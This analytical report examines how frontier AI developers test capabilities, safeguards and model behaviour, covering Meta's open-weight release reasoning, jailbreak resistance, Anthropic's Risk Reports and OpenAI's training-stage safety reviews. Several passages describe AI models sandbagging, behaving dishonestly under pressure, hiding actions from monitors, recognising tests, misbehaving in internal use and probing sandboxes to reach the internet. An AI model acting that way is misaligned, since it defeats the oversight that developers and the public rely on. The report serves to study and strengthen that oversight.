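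How much this restriction achieves is open to dispute. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI had reserved its most capable cybersecurity model for vetted teams, then put GPT-6.2 models with comparable capabilities on general sale two weeks later. PYMNTS concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. That is about right only if the public models' refusals fail. Whether they do is a question for safeguard tests, and a practical one, because OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and had to adjust their refusals.

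Another cyber capability test of an OpenAI flagship would now have much less effect on decisions. OpenAI claims a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, and its framework has no level above Critical. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while the security company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but the model's classification under the framework is the same whichever of them is right. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a fifth level of risk. A new level would make the tests useful again only if OpenAI attached a further action to it, such as withholding the model from general sale.

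Capability tests still matter for cheaper models, because a low price doesn't show that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to developers at $1 per million input tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, so OpenAI kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says that Terra performs on par with Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks. Terra's price suggests a modest office tool, as does OpenAI's own example of a job for it, entering suppliers' invoices into accounting software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it solved only about half the tasks on a hard programming benchmark, and that OpenAI recommends larger models for the most complex code.

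OpenAI could have given Terra those protections without testing it, and for one model that might have taken less work. But a developer with many models can't sensibly put its strictest controls on all of them, so it needs to know which ones are dangerous. Tests also distinguished between two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, which came out together and have similar general scores. Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, and Sol did not. OpenAI described new safeguards for both, so it isn't clear how much the difference in results mattered.

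### When anyone can download the model

Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the same protections that a theft would, so whether publishing is safe depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

The earlier example shows how this changes the value of a capability test. The test flags 90% of capable models and clears 70% of the others. Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10, and causes a loss of 100 if the model is capable. The developer should publish only if the probability that the model is capable is below 10%. If the probability is 20%, a developer with no test would withhold the weights. With the test, it would publish the 580 of every 1,000 such models that are cleared, including 20 that are capable. The benefit is 5,800 and the loss is 2,000, for a net gain of 3,800, so the test is worth 3.8 per model.

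The same test can change the decision if the starting probability is between about 4% and 44%. For a developer that could add safeguards, the range was only 0.4% to 7.3%. The range is wider here because the only precaution left, keeping the weights private, costs ten times as much as the safeguards. The developer therefore has more reason to find out whether it is necessary.

Meta had to make this kind of decision about Code World Model (CWM), which writes and reasons about code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 11, 2026) compares CWM with three open models that people could already download.

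| Test | Human experts | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 22.0 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.0 | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | Not given | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
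| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | Not given | 25.0 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

A fairly small model built for programming matched human specialists at troubleshooting work with viruses and other pathogens. In 2025, developers added safeguards partly because models scored above the expert average on a virology test.

Meta published the weights because of the results in the other columns. It considered marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, and reasoned that withholding CWM protects nobody if a would-be attacker can already download a stronger model. Meta therefore concluded that the release was unlikely to meaningfully increase biological, chemical or cyber risk, and placed the model within the "moderate" level of its framework.

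The reasoning is mostly sound for this model. On all three tests with an expert score, CWM's 95% interval lies entirely below that of gpt-oss-120b. None of the four models fully broke into any of the ten practice machines in the cyber tests. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge without attempting it. If that was a mild refusal, gpt-oss-120b is more capable than its results suggest, and CWM adds even less.

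The main gap is that Meta tested CWM only as published, not after retraining, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, because a single expert can retrain the model and post the result for everybody else. CWM might gain more from such training than gpt-oss-120b does, or less, and the scores for the unmodified models can't show which. Meta acknowledges that testing this would be valuable and intends to do it.

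The hacking tests did not push the models hard either. The models had only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, though Meta found that extra time made almost no difference. A limit that lowers every model's score equally does little harm to a comparison, but it would matter a great deal if Meta had claimed that CWM was harmless in absolute terms.

Judging releases by marginal risk is more troubling as a general rule than it was in this case, because it sets no limit on how dangerous a published model can be. Once one careless developer publishes a dangerous model, every other developer can publish an equally dangerous one and correctly claim to add little risk. The problem gets worse if "comparable" is read loosely. If each new release may score 3 points higher than the best existing model, ten releases can add 30 points without any of them standing out. A developer could avoid this by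 also setting an absolute level above which it won't publish, whatever others have done.

Meta also ran a propensity test that pressured CWM to contradict its own knowledge in 1,000 scenarios. Judged by its final answers, CWM stayed honest in 44.8% of the cases where the testers could establish that knowledge, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Meta published the model anyway. It also left out preliminary results on power-seeking and resistance to correction, because it thought the research was too immature to interpret. Meta based the release on the capability comparison rather than the behaviour test, the reverse of OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

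That is partly justified, because users can change a published model's default behavior. Meta raised CWM's honesty by more than 10 points with a better system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. But most people who download a model don't retrain it, so a model that is dishonest by default can still mislead many of them.

Developers behind the frontier can be in a similar position even if they keep their weights private. If a company's model probably lacks a dangerous capability but might have it, a test can change the decision about safeguards. CWM's scores are a reason not to skip that test just because a model is small or was built for something else.

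### Choosing what to block, and for whom

Even when developers can't use a capability test to decide whether a model needs safeguards, they can use it to help decide what those safeguards should do. The three GPT-5.6 models share a High designation in biology, but OpenAI gave them safeguards "adapted to each model's capability profile". To do this, a developer needs test results for each topic. If a model can only repeat textbook material on one subject but can solve hard practical problems in another, blocking the first subject frustrates biologists without making anyone safer.

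Capability results for each topic would also make refusal rates easier to interpret. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. How serious this is depends on whether Sol's answers to the other 34% are correct. SecureBio doesn't grade that, but a separate capability test on the same topics could. OpenAI could then start its repairs with the topics on which the model is both willing to answer and able to answer correctly.

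The threshold a model has reached also affects which safeguards can work. Novices tend to need help that is easy to recognize, such as basic steps for a known pathogen, while experts may ask for things that look like ordinary research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. It warns that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity. A filter that blocked every such request would also block a lot of legitimate medical research. So if capability tests show that a model gives experts substantial help, the developer has to rely more on checking who the users are.

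OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can demonstrate a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for it, and control over who can access it. Customers must also have qualified people review the model's output before it informs experiments. Infobae reports that the model refused 9.4% of questions on a hazardous-knowledge test, up from 1.8% for its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Its score on a medicinal chemistry test rose from 28.9% to 49.6%. The rise in refusals would fit a policy of restricting more capable models more tightly, even for approved users, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

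A safeguard that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next. Some jailbreaks get past a filter but make the model's answers worse, which is reassuring only while the degraded answers are useless. Suppose a jailbreak lowers any model's score by a third, and answers start to help a novice at a score of 60%. A model that normally scores 75% drops to 50%, so the jailbreak is harmless. Its successor drops from 93% to 62%, so the same jailbreak now gets dangerous help past the same filter. A test that only counted blocked requests would show no change.

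New abilities can also open a route to harm that existing safeguards don't cover. For example, a company might control dangerous protein design by restricting access to specialised biology models, but that would do little to stop a general model from producing designs by reasoning and writing ordinary code. The company would have to extend its filters to requests that look like programming, and it would only know to do so if somebody had tested whether the general model could design proteins.

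## Has evaluation practice changed?

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing more evidence about safeguards and model behaviour than in mid-2025. Neither had given up capability tests to make room for this work, although the value-of-information argument recommends doing so. Many of their capability tests now concern a higher threshold, where the result can still change a decision.

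### The system cards, then and now

In July 2025, the biology tests of ChatGPT agent mainly served to decide whether the model had reached OpenAI's High capability threshold. The GPT-6.2 system card, published sixteen months later, has one set of biology tests for High, another for Critical, and a third that is only informational. It also has separate capability tests for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

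The biology tests for High no longer decide whether a model gets that designation. But sets of written questions take little effort to rerun, and an unexpected drop in the score can be a sign of refusals or sandbagging.

OpenAI was already testing safeguards at length in 2025. Its report on ChatGPT agent covered refusals, monitoring, outside red teams and account bans. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 card covers similar material, including jailbreak resistance and real-time safeguards. Much of the shift towards safeguard testing had therefore happened by the first declarations.

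Behaviour tests became prominent later. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes separate tests of whether the two models obey restrictions, respect an automated reviewer, heed warnings, avoid deceiving users and report obstacles they meet. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI also tested whether the model would exploit a honeypot while struggling with difficult hacking problems.

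Failures in real use prompted some of this work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. This is a sound way to improve a set of tests, but each new test covers a fault that somebody has already seen.

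OpenAI also changed which findings it puts at the front of its cards. In July 2026, the first of six main points in the GPT-5.6 card concerned cyber capability. In September, the overview of GPT-6 Astra gave much more space to behaviour. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also started to monitor all customer use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment. But OpenAI disclosed that monitors could detect bad behaviour less reliably from Astra's reasoning and actions than from Sol's.

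Release decisions changed in a similar way. ChatGPT agent's release depended on a capability designation and a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could request further evaluation or stronger protections. By November 2026, OpenAI also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra on such grounds.

Anthropic's cards changed less in this respect, because the Opus 4 card of May 2025 already included an alignment assessment. After Opus 4, the biology tests targeted a higher threshold, first ASL-4 and later CB-2, because that was the threshold a test could still affect. The clearest reduction in capability testing at either company is Anthropic's decision not to repeat its planning trial for Opus 4.6.

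### What a list of tests hides

Counting the tests of each type is a poor measure of effort because some tests take much more work than others. If a card lists ten capability tests that took two staff-days each and one red-team exercise that took 100, capability tests make up 91% of the list but only a sixth of the work. The number of pages given to each type may not match the work either. A company may also leave out some of its tests or describe a minor one at length because it went well.

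Two tests on the list may also differ in how much reasoning effort the model used. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran capability tests at the models' maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit of their abilities. It ran safety tests, such as those on forbidden content and mental health, at the lowest setting in use, because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use. Both choices make sense for a chatbot, but an agent that works on a hard problem for hours is likely to use much more reasoning. A good safety result at the lowest setting is therefore weak evidence about the behaviour that caused the incidents of 2026.

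Spending would be a better measure, but companies publish little about it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20% to computing costs during development. This covers running a safeguard rather than testing one, so it doesn't show how OpenAI divides its evaluation budget.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

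In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, separating the protections it will pursue whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Its reasons included the zone of ambiguity in biology, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need at higher levels for protections that one company can't provide alone. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

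The rewrite also dropped a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

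Anthropic's old pledge committed it to fixing its safeguards or stopping if a test showed they were inadequate. The new policy is much weaker because it allows the company to pause but doesn't require it to. Anthropic can instead publish the gap and continue. A safeguard test is useful to a developer only if the result could change what the developer does, so the new policy could make these tests less useful just as Anthropic's safety claims come to depend on them.

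Anthropic argues that it could have kept the old structure only by defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, which would have defeated their purpose. This has some merit, because a promise that a company expects to break is also of little use. But the argument applies mainly to state attackers and future models. It is less persuasive for filters against novices, which Anthropic has already built at a cost it considers reasonable.

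Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of firm commitments for future levels. The roadmap lists non-binding goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress against them. One goal is to develop a largely automated red-teaming method that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do together. If that works, it would greatly increase safeguard testing without many more testers.

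### Inside the Risk Reports

The revised policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must use it to explain how its models' capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the protections fit together, and to estimate the overall risk.

Anthropic had tried out the format in 2025. It counts its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards as an early version, and it then wrote a pilot report on the state of risk in early summer. It gave METR and an internal "Stress-Testing Team" the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate.

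The first full report, in February 2026, opens with sabotage by the models themselves, whereas the main question about Opus 4 had been whether it could help people make weapons. Anthropic combined the results of its alignment tests with general reasons to expect good behaviour, such as experience with earlier models. In April it assessed Claude Mythos Preview separately. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted errors that showed its standard of rigour was too low for more capable models.

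In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which covers February to July, two of the four risk assessments got worse, though none rose above "low".

| Risk | Assessment in August | What it depended on most |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Up from "very low" to "low" | How the models behave and whether they could hide it |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Worse than first reported | Whether the filters were running |
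| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Whether models can replace scarce experts |
| Automated AI research | Still "low", with less confidence | Capability tests that no longer show gains |

The evidence in the first two rows is mainly about safeguards or behaviour, and in the other two it is mainly about capability, so no single split of the testing budget would suit all four.

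In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic separates faults it has seen in its models, such as unwanted behaviour in particular situations, from faults that nobody has found yet. It considers how likely each kind is and how much harm could follow, and counts mitigations as reducing the total risk. Its most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

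A hypothetical example shows why that claim matters so much. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a known fault and a 5% chance of having an undiscovered one, and either fault leads to serious harm only if the model can act unnoticed. If the model has a 1% chance of being able to act unnoticed, the risks of serious harm are 0.5% and 0.05%. If the next model has a 20% chance, both risks are twenty times as high, even though it is no more inclined to misbehave than the first.

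The case that Anthropic's models will behave acceptably therefore relies in part on an inability argument, the kind that developers had to give up for biology. Testers can check this argument by asking a model to complete a forbidden side task while monitors watch for it. This capability evaluation is very useful because a bad result would weaken the whole case. But a model that was good at hiding its actions might be able to hide that skill in the test.

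Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because the August report disclosed alarming things that Anthropic did not have to reveal, such as the gap in its classifiers. An ordinary system card, written for the launch of one model, might never have mentioned that gap.

### OpenAI moves its reviews into training

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could no longer treat release as the first point at which a model could do harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that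 makes it hard for the arguments to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and have a monitor that alerts staff and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.

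That last rule would base a decision on measured evaluation awareness, which few developers have done. But it could backfire, because a model could pass just by no longer mentioning tests in its written reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by keeping the automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't reward a model for writing harmless-looking thoughts.

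The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process for a model's whole life, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. By then OpenAI also listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
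| Internal deployment | OpenAI's employees, for practical work | More reliance on alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring of all tool use |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. During research, for example, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests the sandbox against the models' actual abilities, so capability still matters as part of the safeguard test.

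Because of the order of the stages, OpenAI relies most on a model's good behaviour when the model has the widest access. This is hard to avoid, because customers have little use for a sealed model. But the evidence for good behaviour is the weakest, and Astra's lower monitorability made one of the supporting protections less reliable. A sensible reviewer would demand much stronger evidence before external deployment than before internal use.

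OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. According to the article, the pause after the September 20 incident lasted 11 days. The new system would have helped only a little that day, because more than two hours passed between the alarm and the end of the training run. An automatic pause, as in the September guidelines, would remove more of that delay.

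OpenAI writes that its conclusions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to consulting either body every time.

### What the frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would still have scored only 54%.

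Their standard has two indicators. A key risk indicator measures danger, for instance through a capability test, and a key control indicator measures how well the protections work. In a good framework, the company sets a control level that must be met whenever the risk indicator reaches a certain level, and explains why the remaining risk would then be acceptable. For example, a company might promise that if a model beats expert virologists, red teamers must need at least 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If they found one in 100 hours, the company would pause.

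Companies have put much more thought into the first half of such pairs. They tend to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. The assessment's median score was 21% for risk treatment, which covers whether companies specify protections and keep checking that they work. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit on risk, nobody can work out whether 100 hours or 500 would be enough.

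Companies did particularly badly on protections against a model that escapes human control, mostly describing open research problems. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Anthropic's condition about having a lead over competitors came two months later and raises the same worry.

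The scores cover only written commitments, and a company can do careful work that its framework never mentions. Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed their practices since then. The scores still matter because outsiders can't hold a company to a protection it never promised.

### What the law adds

Written promises now have some legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice,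 which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

Both regimes cover protections as well as capabilities. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with them, and the framework describes how it assesses and mitigates risks from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI applies it to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. The July attack shows why internal use needs to be covered, since it happened during an internal evaluation.

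Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them an incentive to make vague ones. Regulators can show that a company broke a promise of 500 hours of jailbreak resistance if its safeguards lasted only 400, but they probably can't show that it broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting minimum requirements for what a framework has to specify.

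The UK is trying a voluntary approach. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026, argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. AISI wants to work with companies to develop better practices, which could later become formal technical standards, but does not intend to impose requirements on them.

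### What outside testers need

Outside testers could check companies' claims about safeguards and behaviour, but they need more access than an ordinary account gives. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, SecureBio tested its capabilities with four knowledge tests and three sets of long tasks, such as programming a laboratory robot and evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio's scientists also questioned a version without guardrails. Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests.

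To test safeguards, outside testers need the product as customers will get it, with all its filters running. They also need the content policy and, ideally, the monitor's reasoning. The UK institute had both for ChatGPT agent. Above all, testers need time to attack again after the company has fixed the flaws they found.

Short tests can't support strong claims. FAR.AI had 40 hours to test ChatGPT agent. If testers find no universal jailbreak in that time, they can be 95% confident only that finding one takes more than about 13 hours on average. To show with the same confidence that the average is more than 100 hours, they would need to test for about 300 hours without a success.

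Behaviour tests need the model's written reasoning, realistic tools and many runs. If a usage cap limited testers to 500 runs, for example, and they saw no bad acts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Testers would also need to know which behaviours the company had already trained against.

Anthropic's policy requires some of this access. In certain circumstances, outside experts without major conflicts of interest must read a Risk Report with little or nothing removed and review it publicly. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. These reviews give outsiders a better view of the company's reasoning, but to check the evidence behind it, they would also need access to the models and safeguards.
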